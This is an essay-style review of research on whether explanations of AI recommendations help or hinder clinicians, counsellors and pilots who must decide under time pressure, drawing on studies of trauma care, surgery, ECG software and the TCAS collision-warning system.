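# Whether Explaining an AI's Recommendation Helps or Hinders People Who Must Decide Quickly

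## What a recommender can explain, and what time pressure changes

An AI recommender is a computer system that proposes a decision for a person to accept or reject. An explanation is anything shown with the proposal to say why the system made it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the rise of explanation research to a programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, started in 2016 with users' trust as its central aim. Researchers disagree about whether explanations help people who must decide in a hurry to catch the system's mistakes or interrupt their own thinking.

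Suppose an ambulance brings a seven-year-old from a car crash to an emergency department. A screen recommends a blood transfusion, and the doctor leading the team has about a minute to decide whether to order one. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) put 35 clinicians through twelve simulated cases of this kind, all based on past patients at a children's hospital in Washington. The clinicians listened to a spoken report that lasted 91 seconds on average, and time ran out 30 seconds after it ended. A doctor is already weighing the case during such a report, and she has to read whatever the screen adds at the same time.

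Besides the word "transfuse", the screen could show the system's reasons, workings, confidence and expected outcomes. Transparency is how much of this a system shows.

| What the screen shows | Example for this child |
|---|---|
| Model internals: how the system computes its output | A statistical model, fitted to the records of past injured children, turns twenty measurements into a probability |
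| Reasons for this one recommendation | Falling blood pressure and a tender abdomen counted most towards transfusion; the child's alertness counted against it |
| Evidence about the case | Systolic blood pressure 78, down from 96 ten minutes ago; heart rate 150 |
| Confidence | An 80% probability that this child needs blood |
| Known limits | Wrong in one past case out of five; untested on children who received fluids in the ambulance |

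Only the evidence is about the child rather than the system. The doctor can check it by looking at the monitor and seeing that the blood pressure is falling, but she can't check the system's reasons this way. Afroogh and colleagues point out that explanations of complex models often come from a second, simpler model that approximates the first, or from estimates of how much each input mattered. They use "faithfulness" to mean how accurately an explanation represents what the original model computed. An unfaithful explanation can give the doctor a good medical reason for transfusing that had little to do with why the system recommended it.

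A system's confidence can also be high when a case falls outside its known limits. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed lay people a system that rates photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. One score gave the likelihood of cancer, and another, the reliability score, measured how similar the image was to those in the model's training data. In one case the cancer score was 98 out of 100, but the reliability score was only 11.

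Doctors do not ask for all five. Before building their display, Mastrianni and colleagues asked 19 physicians what they would consider when a system advised them about a transfusion. Seventeen said they would consider the recommended treatment, fifteen the probability that the patient would receive it, and fifteen the patient information that the model had used. Only three wanted details of how the developers had built the model, and only three wanted its performance record. That preference is understandable at a bedside, but it leaves out what a doctor would need to judge how good the advice is. Some clinicians in the later experiment ignored the recommendations partly because nobody had told them how the developers trained the system.

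### Right advice, wrong advice and trust

The recommendation is either right or wrong, and the doctor either accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes. Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice are the good outcomes. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and the child receives blood it did not need. Rejecting right advice is underreliance, and a child who needs blood goes without it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines overreliance more broadly, to include delegating a decision to an AI system when that is inappropriate. An advantage of the narrower definition is that experimenters can count the cases that meet it.

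Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system matches the system's actual reliability, both overall and case by case. It is easy to confuse with a high level of trust, and a hypothetical example shows the difference. A recommender advises a doctor on whether to transfuse and is right in 80 cases out of 100. Because there are only two options, a doctor who rejects wrong advice makes the correct decision.

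| The doctor | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected (underreliance) | Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80 recommendations and chooses well | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 92 |
| Accepts 95 after reading persuasive explanations | 79 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 83 |
| Accepts all 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Accepts 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |

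A doctor who goes from accepting 80 well-chosen recommendations to accepting 95 would show a gain in trust on a questionnaire. But she now accepts three right recommendations that she would have rejected and twelve wrong ones that she would have caught, so she makes nine more mistakes. If a system is right 80% of the time, a doctor who accepts 80% of its advice at random looks perfectly calibrated. She still does worse than a colleague who accepts everything, because her rejections are unrelated to the system's errors. An explanation is useful when it helps a doctor tell the right recommendations from the wrong ones.

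Ratings of trust are therefore weak evidence that an explanation works. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured what people did with AI advice and concluded that trust and confidence ratings do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on it appropriately. Different ratings may not measure distinct things. In the study by Ventura and colleagues, 418 people rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and the three ratings were almost interchangeable, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. Their ratings also did not come to match the system's performance better over fifteen cases, even though they were under no time pressure.

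Counting acceptances is also flawed, because if the doctor had already decided to transfuse, we can't tell from her agreement whether she relied on the AI. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer first, then see the advice, then revise. This procedure makes reliance visible, but it also gives people a moment to think for themselves, which an emergency may not allow. Twenty of the 22 experiments also used novices rather than people who knew the task or the system.

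A more basic difficulty, which Benk and Sokol (2026) raise in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, is that trust calibration presupposes that somebody knows the right answer and that the options are fixed. Even a yes-or-no question about blood does not always have a known right answer. Two physicians independently reviewed 28 candidate cases for the trauma experiment and disagreed about four, which Mastrianni and colleagues left out. Calibration can still apply to decisions like this one, where most cases have an agreed answer, but because it needs such an answer, experiments tend to omit the cases on which experts disagree.

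### What people do when time is short

Time pressure here means having less time than the person would need to decide at their usual standard. A minute is therefore ample for a surgeon who recognises internal bleeding in ten seconds, but far too little for a trainee who has never seen it. Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020), in *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, similarly distinguish a time constraint, which is any deadline, from time pressure, which arises only when the person feels the need to cope with that deadline.

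Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, draw on laboratory research to describe how people cope with time pressure. Some work faster, and some attend only to what seems most important. Some stop comparing every option on every point and pick the one that does best on the point that matters most. People also fall back on what has worked before. These strategies can be reasonable, since a rough idea of several good options can be more useful at the deadline than a complete picture of one. Maule and Summers also list benefits of time pressure, such as making people less likely to put off hard choices.

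Eye-tracking shows the narrowing more directly. In *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) had students choose between a sure sum and a gamble of equal expected value. With a one-second limit, the students looked at fewer points and for less time. Wording also swayed them more. When a sure 15 yuan out of 60 was described as keeping 15, they leaned further towards taking it, and when it was described as losing 45, they leaned further towards the gamble. However, the first experiment had only 26 students, and Maule and Summers cite an older study in which time pressure weakened this effect. The reduced search is a firmer finding, as *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* summarises earlier experiments in which people short of time also used fewer pieces of information and searched less deeply.

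However, using fewer cues does not always save time. *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both* (Bobadilla-Suarez and Love, 2017) compared two simple decision rules. Take-the-Best relies on the most important cue that separates the options, while Tallying counts the cues in favour of each. Take-the-Best needs less information, but people were slower at it and did worse under time pressure, because finding the right cue and ignoring the others takes attention. When the experimenters changed the layout to make the cue easier to find, the result reversed. This suggests that the layout of an explanation on a trauma screen may matter as much as its length.

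Extra information is much less useful when people don't have time to use it. Van der Vegt and colleagues asked 109 medical students, doctors and nurses to answer sixteen clinical questions, first from memory and then using a search engine with a limit of three, six or nine minutes. When people reported little time pressure, searching raised the share of correct answers from 36% to 65%. When they reported high pressure, the share rose only from 31% to 41%, and they switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than under low pressure. Part of the gap may be due to the difficulty of the questions rather than the time limit, since people rated the pressure themselves after each question and a harder question would feel more rushed.

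Experienced doctors do not always perform worse when they hurry. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, a narrative review, describes an experiment in which 42 physicians who believed they were falling behind answered faster and less accurately, and two others that did not reproduce the result. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, emergency physicians under time pressure listed possible diagnoses sooner, with no statistically significant change in how often the list included the expected one. The samples are too small to rule out a real loss, but emergency physicians routinely make rapid decisions, and a familiar pattern is often the correct one.

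Under time pressure, people can use the recommendation itself as a shortcut. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside the image. One measure of reliance was how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate. An expert who first said 30%, saw an AI estimate of 50% and settled on 40% had moved half the way, a weight of 0.5. The experts relied on the advice more under a time limit. Wrong advice overturned correct judgments about 7% of the time overall, and no more often with the limit than without it, but the resulting errors were larger under the limit. Rosbach and colleagues note that some earlier experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less.

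### Deadlines, stakes and workload

Time pressure, high stakes and heavy workload can each occur without the others, though experiments often combine them. A trauma doctor faces all three when she has a minute to decide how to treat a child who may die, while three colleagues ask her questions. A surgeon planning a dangerous operation for next week faces high stakes but no time pressure. A ward doctor with twenty stable patients has a heavy workload, even if none of her decisions is urgent or high-stakes.

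Stakes, deadlines and workload can also have opposing effects on whether people check a recommendation. High stakes give a person more reason to spend time and effort finding out whether it is right. A short deadline makes some checks impossible, however much the person wants to make them. A heavy workload draws attention elsewhere even when there is time to check, and much of the research on overreliance comes from settings where people juggle several tasks.

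Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025), in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, partly separated the effects of stress from those of time pressure. Their 42 participants, mostly students, solved puzzles about which items fit within a weight limit, with up to 40 seconds for each. Before one session, they gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of two supposed experts, a procedure that reliably produces stress. Before the other, they did a harmless version unobserved. Higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol were associated with worse decisions, and performance fell most when stress and time pressure coincided. In *Stressed and rushed?*, a plain-language account in Pursuit, the researchers made the stronger claim that stress had little effect without time pressure. They found the combined effect only when they looked back through the data,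 so it needs testing in a new experiment. The study also didn't test the effect of higher stakes, since a correct answer paid 70 Australian cents in both sessions.

### The comparison that matters

The question is whether explaining a recommendation makes the final decision more accurate, or faster at equal accuracy, than giving the same recommendation without an explanation.

Many experiments make a different comparison. In the trauma study by Mastrianni and colleagues, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high when clinicians saw a summary of the patient's condition together with a recommendation as when they had no AI support. The summary alone brought no detectable improvement. No group saw the recommendation without the summary, so the study gives good reason to provide both but does not show how much the summary added to the recommendation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance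 in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design that can measure an explanation's added effect by showing people the prediction and its explanation at separate stages of the same decision.

Accuracy and reliance also need to be measured separately. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compares a prediction shown alone with the same prediction accompanied by different styles of written explanation. The explanations changed how often people followed the AI but did not change overall accuracy. People were best at following correct predictions and resisting incorrect ones when they saw the prediction alone. The experiment's response times should be read with care because the clock for explained predictions started only after the last word of the explanation had appeared. A doctor with one minute to decide loses part of it while the explanation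 appears, so a fair test starts the clock when the recommendation arrives.

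## The argument that explanations interrupt deliberation, from the operating theatre

*When time is of the essence* (Wabro, Herrmann and Winkler, 2025) uses a surgical case to challenge general calls for explainable AI in medicine. It argues that doctors who must act at once often can't consider an explanation properly, so explanations may not improve their decisions. In a short summary of the work, *Could XAI harm patients in time-sensitive environments?*, Wabro compares explainable systems with "black boxes", whose workings users cannot see. Wabro concludes that a well-designed black box may be ethically preferable to a less well-designed explainable system that falls short of what was promised, and adds that explanations could physically harm patients in extreme cases.

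Suppose a surgeon is removing part of a patient's liver when blood starts to fill the wound. An AI system that analyses the camera picture recommends clamping the vessels that supply the liver, which she could do in seconds. Beside the recommendation, a heat map colours the parts of the picture that most influenced the system. To use it, she has to look away from the wound, remember what the colours mean and decide whether they fall in a sensible place. If they fall on the glare from a steel instrument instead of on the blood, the recommendation could be unsound, or the heat map could just be wrong about what influenced the system.

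Wabro's conclusion only compares a good system without explanations to a worse one with them, so someone who favours explanations could accept it and ask for better explanations. In general, Wabro and colleagues would endorse explainable systems only where neither scientific evidence nor the views of the people involved weigh against doing so. Their work draws on interviews with software engineers in computational cardiology, who are well placed to say how explanation methods go wrong but less so to say what surgeons do with them.

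A stronger claim is that even a competent explanation can do harm when time is short. The case for it combines Wabro and colleagues' points with research on how experts decide:

1. Attention is scarce in an emergency, so reading one thing means missing another.
2. Experts decide quickly by recognising patterns.
3. An account of model internals is about the system, but the surgeon's question is about the patient.
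4. Reading the account displaces her own reasoning.
5. She cannot find flaws in it in the time available.

The argument also assumes that the recommendation is good enough to be worth following without an explanation. Like an explanation, a recommendation takes attention and can displace the surgeon's reasoning. If she were usually right when she disagreed with the system, the same premises would support switching it off.

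### Attention and expert judgment

The premise about attention is the easiest to accept, since people under a time limit look at less information. But a short reason can replace a longer search. "Blood pressure 78, down from 96" saves a doctor from scrolling through ten minutes of readings. In one study covered by *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of hospital staff's views of such systems, staff asked for displays that minimise the time and energy they spend interpreting data. Some systems in the review reduced workload, but staff felt that another increased it by flagging more high-risk patients for them to check.

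However, *Explainable AI in medicine* describes a tension between explaining accurately how an output came about and explaining it in a way a clinician can grasp. A six-word explanation is easy to grasp, but it can't describe how a complex model combined twenty measurements. The reasons that save a surgeon time will therefore tend to be facts about the patient rather than descriptions of the model's calculation.

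The premise about expertise comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how experienced fire commanders made decisions and found that they seldom compared options. In his recognition-primed decision model, an expert recognizes a familiar kind of situation and so has a sense of which signs matter, what should happen next and which action usually works. She imagines carrying out that action and goes ahead if she foresees no problem. Otherwise, she adapts the action or thinks of another. If events don't go as she expected, she considers that she may have misread the situation.

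On this model, the surgeon's deliberation about the bleeding liver may consist of a few seconds of imagining the clamp in place. A display that takes ten seconds to read could use up all that time. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, draws on Klein's work to caution against designs that try to override intuition with structured thinking. Miller cites Coderre and colleagues (2003), who found that intuition led to significantly better diagnoses in gastroenterology than testing hypotheses step by step.

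However, recognition depends on having seen similar cases. A trainee who has never dealt with this kind of bleeding has no pattern to recognise. In the review of hospital staff's views, staff considered explainable systems particularly useful for less experienced doctors and during night shifts. Experts can also recognise the wrong pattern. Miller attributes many poor decisions to fixation, in which a person looks for evidence for one hypothesis without considering others, and a reason to suspect something else could break the fixation. Klein's model therefore most supports leaving out explanations when an experienced surgeon faces an ordinary case, which is also when she least needs a recommender.

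### Evidence about the patient instead of the system

A doctor who receives a recommendation has to work out what is wrong with the patient and whether the system's advice is sound. Miller argues that the usual "recommend and explain" approach addresses only the second. To diagnose a patient, a doctor starts from the symptoms, thinks of conditions that could cause them and looks for evidence for and against each. An explanation starts from the system's diagnosis and describes what produced it, so the doctor has to work backwards to learn anything about the patient.

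Some details in an explanation are useless to an emergency doctor. Lim, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare*, give the example of a model that uses a patient's hair colour as a stand-in for something else that predicts the outcome. This might interest a developer or an auditor, but the doctor can't act on it. Lim and colleagues suggest that emergency staff may want only information that affects what they do next, and that irrelevant details may hinder them.

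Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, found a similar preference in a Norwegian hospital. They spent 18 months following a team that was developing a system to predict an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Standard explanation methods did not satisfy the clinicians. They came to trust the system through a simple graph of its prediction, which they could compare with their own assessment of the child. The trial involved only three clinicians and nine infants, and the clinicians saw each prediction after they had decided on further treatment. It therefore shows what made them trust the system, but not that it improved their decisions, none of which was urgent.

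Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", provides evidence for and against the options a person is considering and does not necessarily recommend any of them. He compares two imaginary friends. Bluster tells you what to do and then justifies it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and points out the reasons for and against it. When Miller asked more than 100 people at a talk which they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. But preferences are a poor guide here, because in experiments by Buçinca and colleagues that Miller also describes, people least liked the designs that most reduced overreliance, such as making them answer before they saw the advice.

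Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with house prices. Their system calculates a "weight of evidence" for each feature of a house and each possible price band:

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature, if the house is in this band) / P(feature, if it is not) ]

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are very well built, compared with 20% of other houses. The ratio is 3 and its logarithm is positive, so good construction is evidence for a high price. If the percentages were reversed, the logarithm would be negative and good construction would be evidence against a high price. When all the price bands are equally common, the system can add up the weights for each band and predict the band with the highest total. The version in the experiment treated the features as independent.

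The main experiment had 302 lay people judge whether each of twelve houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of the house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the system's recommendation and the weights behind it. A second group saw the same weights and a third saw the weights for all three price bands, both without a recommendation. For the groups that saw no recommendation, overreliance and underreliance in the table are measured against the prediction the system made but did not display.

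| | Recommendation and its weights | The same weights, no recommendation | Weights for all three bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance when the system was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Underreliance when the system was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score penalises people for being confident in wrong answers and doubtful about right ones. The people who saw evidence for every price band had the best Brier scores, and they took no longer than the others. That supports Miller, but Le and colleagues had chosen the houses so that the system was wrong about half of them. A display that makes people less inclined to agree with a system will look good when the system is wrong that often.

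With a more accurate system, the result could reverse. If the rates in the table stayed the same and the system were right half the time, people would rely on it wrongly in about 46 cases out of 100 with a recommendation, and in about 39 with evidence for every band. If it were right 95% of the time, the figures would be about 21 and 26. They would be equal at an accuracy of about 76%. This calculation is only a rough guide, because people might behave differently with a better system. But hospitals would presumably want a surgical recommender to be right far more than half the time.

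The experiment also had no short deadline, and it involved lay people. Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions that leave time to explore the options. His criticism of recommending and explaining may apply in an operating theatre, but his alternative could take even longer to use. A version that showed only the strongest evidence against the action the surgeon is about to take might fit Klein's model better, but Le and colleagues' experiment did not test this.

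### What an explanation draws attention away from

Reading an explanation could displace a person's reasoning by taking time or by steering their attention towards the wrong thing. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, found signs of the second problem at a public employment service in the European Union. When people register as unemployed there, a counsellor assesses their risk of staying unemployed for a year or more. From October 2019 to June 2020, 156 counsellors at six job centres saw a system's risk rating and probability score, and could keep the rating or replace it. At three of the centres, they also saw the six features that contributed most to the rating. The researchers later checked who had stayed unemployed. Since both groups received the same recommendation, comparing them lets us judge the explanation itself.

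The system associated a college education with a higher risk of long-term unemployment, while the counsellors tended to believe the opposite. Wan and colleagues examined 5,728 cases that the system had rated high-risk. Counsellors who saw explanations were less accurate than those who did not, by about 3.5 percentage points when college education was not among the listed features and about 14 points when it was. Most of the additional loss in accuracy occurred when counsellors overrode the system.

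Wan and colleagues think the explanation drew the counsellors' attention to the feature they disagreed about and away from others that mattered. They did not measure attention, however, and the counsellors may have noticed everything but trusted their own belief about graduates. Each group included only three job centres, so some of the difference could also come from the centres themselves. The researchers acknowledge that the same kind of conflict could improve decisions if the counsellors had information that the system lacked. They also did not test the effect of time pressure. Still, the study shows that an explanation can make professionals less accurate in their ordinary work, even when it has only six items.

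A hospital doctor raised the same worry about software that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. If the software were "drawing attention to one thing, you'd be necessarily neglecting another area", the doctor said. The doctor was one of 23 British clinicians, including emergency doctors, cardiologists and general practitioners, interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues, 2025). Most had no particular wish to understand how an algorithm reached its conclusion, provided it was highly accurate, and one emergency doctor said, "I actually want to know less". Clinicians also said that emergencies leave no time to reason about a computer's output.

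That remark expresses the interruption argument well, but it came from one person. A few others valued explainable algorithms, partly because they wanted to know a system's weaknesses. The majority view carries some weight because the interviewers were developing an explainable ECG algorithm and had little reason to want this answer. However, the clinicians were talking about a future system they imagined to be accurate. Most did not trust their current software, which one called "wildly inaccurate".

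One reply is that a busy doctor can ignore an explanation. Miller reports that many people in experiments do, and he observed expert board-game players who mostly ignored both the advice and the explanations that came with it. The clinicians in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* gave priority to their own assessment of the patient, and they were not troubled when different methods produced conflicting explanations of the same prediction. An unread explanation cannot interrupt a doctor for long, but it also doesn't help.

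The risk is greater when someone takes in an explanation at a glance. Miller cites research in which people who engaged with explanations became overconfident, even when the explanations contained no useful information. One of the ECG interviewees, a doctor, said this could happen when the software colours part of the trace, because the colour shows that the system has detected that part, which "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". A coloured patch takes almost no time to see, so a shorter explanation would not remove this problem.

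### Rejecting advice without seeing the reasons

Wabro and colleagues press the premise about hidden flaws hardest. Explanation methods make errors of their own, and Wabro says that finding them often takes a detailed analysis, which there is no time for in an emergency. Even people without an urgent deadline can miss them. For one house in the study by Le and colleagues, the evidence pointed to a medium price when the true price was high, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three price bands chose medium. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that explanations often increase clinicians' trust without making it more appropriate, although some of the studies it covers had the opposite result.

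But removing a flawed explanation does not correct a flawed recommendation. A junior doctor told Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues about an ECG on which the machine had printed "STEMI", the name of a severe type of heart attack. The doctor saw no sign of one on the trace and was terrified. The recommendation came with no explanation, and it badly interrupted the doctor's reasoning. If the machine had marked the part of the trace behind its diagnosis, the doctor could have looked there first.

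*Percentages and reasons* (Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler, 2024) analyses this predicament. A doctor has first-order evidence about a patient, such as a scan, a test result or the feel of the abdomen. A recommendation without an explanation is higher-order evidence, or evidence that someone or something else has evidence. Two doctors who disagree can show each other what they saw, but a doctor who disagrees with a black box can only consider how often it has been right.

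If the system is always right, she should follow it, and if it is right less often than she is, she can reasonably keep to her own view. If they are right equally often, she should look again at her evidence and may then keep to her view. The case is hard when the system is right more often than she is but still makes mistakes. Herrmann treats this as the normal situation, since high success rates are one of the main reasons to use medical AI.

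In Herrmann's example, a system is right 95% of the time and a doctor is right 85% of the time. Suppose that the question has a yes-or-no answer and that their errors are unrelated. In 2,000 cases they would disagree 370 times, and the system would be right in 285 of these and the doctor in 85. If she can't tell which disagreements are which, her best policy is never to overrule the system, so 85 patients receive the wrong decision although she had judged their cases correctly. An explanation would help if it led her to overrule the system in more of those 85 cases than of the other 285. Otherwise, she would do as well or better without it.

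In practice she would know more than the two success rates. She can tell whether she is tired, whether the images look unusual and whether this is a textbook case, so she has some idea of when her own judgment is likely to fail. Herrmann argues that she has much less idea of when the system will fail, because AI systems sometimes make strange errors on cases that people find easy. In one example, a system gave a 99% probability that a dragonfly was a manhole cover. To decide about the patient, she therefore has to judge the system too, contrary to the premise that only the patient matters to her. Coloured glare on a steel instrument would be a valuable clue to such an error if she had time to interpret it. Herrmann still doubts that explanations can fully solve the problem.

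### Who answers for the decision

Herrmann's paper also deals with responsibility. It extends the argument of Grote and Berens (2020), who object that a doctor who uses a black box may be accountable for a diagnosis she had no means to evaluate. The interruption argument does not directly answer this objection. Even if a surgeon decides better without explanations, she may later have to tell a patient's family why she followed advice that turned out to be wrong, and "the system is usually right" is a weak justification.

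Herrmann, Wabro and Winkler prefer to reconsider whether the doctor should bear ultimate responsibility, rather than require explanations. It seems unfair to blame someone for accepting advice if nobody could have predicted a strange error and the explanation would not have revealed it. Lim and colleagues add that ethics and law already recognise that intense pressure and uncertainty can reduce a person's accountability. Of the 33 papers they reviewed on AI in emergency healthcare, 29 discussed transparency or explainability but only 13 discussed moral accountability. The papers rarely considered what difference urgency makes. Lim and colleagues think some gains in performance would, at least in theory, be worth a loss of transparency.

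Moving responsibility away from the surgeon helps only if someone else takes it on. A hospital that tells its surgeons to follow an AI's unexplained recommendations in emergencies would need its own grounds for trusting the system, such as evidence of how well it performs on similar patients. Those grounds can be statistical, because the hospital is choosing a policy for many patients and has time to study the results.

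The European Union's AI Act divides the duties in a similar way. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* notes that AI-based decision support for clinicians counts as high-risk under the Act. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

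Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of the danger of relying on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system.

Neither article requires an explanation beside every recommendation, so a system that showed a surgeon only its advice and a warning about unfamiliar cases might comply if its users had good instructions and training. But being able to override the system is of little use to a surgeon who cannot tell when to do so, and a regulator could reasonably ask how the surgeon is supposed to know. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European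 Commission proposed a delay until as late as August 2028. Under either date, the duties do not yet apply to a surgical recommender of this kind.

### Explaining before or after the emergency

Surgeons can receive some of the reasons for an AI's recommendation before or after an operation. *Can surgeons trust AI?* takes the opposite side from Wabro and colleagues and calls explainability inevitable if AI is to become integral to surgical care. But its examples are questions surgeons ask when preparing for an operation or looking back on one, such as whether the advice would have changed if the tumour had been further from the aorta or the patient five years younger. *Unveiling the Algorithm* similarly lists case reviews, litigation and scrutiny by colleagues among the uses of explanations in surgery, all of which come afterwards.

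Not everyone would be content with explanations only before or after a decision. *Artificial intelligence explainability* says that regulators need them before a system enters use, accident investigators after an incident, and expert users at the same time as the decision. But this covers decision support in general and makes no exception for decisions that someone has to make within a minute.

Explaining in advance could also prevent some interruptions. Wan and colleagues recommend telling counsellors how the developers trained the model and why a college education might go with a higher risk of long-term unemployment. A counsellor who had heard this in training could have argued about it there, instead of first encountering the conflict during an appointment. A briefing might also have helped the trauma clinicians who ignored recommendations partly because they did not know how the developers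 had trained the system. Wan and colleagues also want people to learn afterwards which of their judgments were right, which the counsellors never did. Over many cases, this feedback could teach a surgeon when to overrule a system, much as experience teaches her to recognise a dangerous bleed.

A briefing can only cover errors that are already known, and a review comes too late for the patient on the table. Neither would alert the surgeon when glare from an instrument causes the system to make an error. She needs a signal during the operation, but it could be much simpler than a heat map. The skin-lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues used a score that measured how similar an image was to the training data. A score like that takes a second or two to read. A low one would give her a reason to rely on her own judgment, though it would not show what had gone wrong.

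## Urgent alerts that give no reasons: aircraft collision warnings and emergency calls

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) commands airline pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close, without giving reasons. Pilots get most of the explanation in advance, when they learn in training how the system works and when it can fail. In 2018, Copenhagen's emergency call centre began a trial of a machine-learning alert that also gave no reasons, and the alert brought no detectable improvement. The differences between the two cases help show when training and procedure can replace an explanation.

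### How a collision warning works

TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate how many seconds remain until it and each of them are closest. The estimate is roughly the distance between the two aircraft divided by their closing speed. Two airliners approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots cover a nautical mile every four seconds, so 35 seconds before they meet they are still almost nine nautical miles apart.

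An alert proceeds in steps, with warning times that the US aviation regulator, the FAA, sets out:

1. Between 20 and 48 seconds before the closest approach, a voice announces "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft appears on the display as an amber circle. The pilots look for it but must not manoeuvre yet.
2. Between 15 and 35 seconds before the closest approach, a voice gives a command such as "Climb, climb". The instruments show the vertical speed to aim for in green and the speeds to avoid in red.
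3. The pilot has five seconds to begin the manoeuvre. For a climb or descent, the target is usually 1,500 feet per minute.
4. TCAS recalculates every second and may strengthen, weaken or reverse the command.
5. A voice announces "Clear of conflict", and the pilots return to their assigned altitude.

The five seconds come from a standard model of pilot response, which Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) use in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* to judge real responses. It assumes that a pilot in level flight takes five seconds to react and about three more to reach the target climb rate. If a command to climb comes 25 seconds before the closest approach, the aircraft gains about 460 feet by then. If the pilot first spent ten seconds reading an explanation, it would gain only about 210 feet. With the same delay and only 15 seconds' warning, it would not have started to climb by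 the closest approach.

The display gives the pilot some evidence by showing where the other aircraft is, but it doesn't show why TCAS chose a climb over a descent. Other reasons never change, so she can learn them on the ground. For example, *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) explains that TCAS never commands a turn, because its horizontal measurements are too noisy.

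Neither TCAS nor its successor, ACAS X, learns in flight. TCAS follows fixed rules that engineers wrote, while ACAS X uses tables that engineers compute in advance. According to FlightGlobal, the version for airliners assesses millions of possible future states with a probabilistic model and looks up the best response. Michael Castle, an engineer who advised the FAA on the system, gave the Flight Safety Foundation an example in which giving no alert had a score of 0.8 and levelling off had a score of 0.1, where lower is better, so ACAS X chose levelling off. It repeats this comparison every second.

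These costs are internal to the model, and a pilot could do nothing with them. The rules of TCAS are easier to state than the tables of ACAS X, but nobody could work through either in five seconds. The difference matters to the engineers who test and upgrade the systems, but pilots may hardly notice it because the new logic sits behind a familiar interface, as Rosenkrans wrote in *ACAS X* (2014).

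### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board, many of them children, and a DHL cargo plane with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was handling two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the cargo plane to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people died (Fortune, 2015).

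The controller could not see what TCAS had commanded. The Tupolev's crew had two contradictory instructions, no reasons for either and less than a minute to choose. A short explanation, such as "The other aircraft is descending too", might have saved them. That one fact settled which instruction to follow, and the controller did not know it. But the crew would have had to take it in and weigh it against the controller's repeated order to descend.

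Aviation authorities instead decided in advance which instruction pilots should follow. Before the collision, the rules were inconsistent about which took priority. Four months after it, the *Safety Letter* (2002) from EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, told pilots to follow the TCAS command and notify the controller as soon as possible. In 2003 the UN's aviation agency specified that pilots must follow the command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. A general rule can work here because the reasons for preferring TCAS are much the same every time. When both aircraft carry it, the two units coordinate their commands and update them every second, while a controller's radar picture takes several seconds to refresh.

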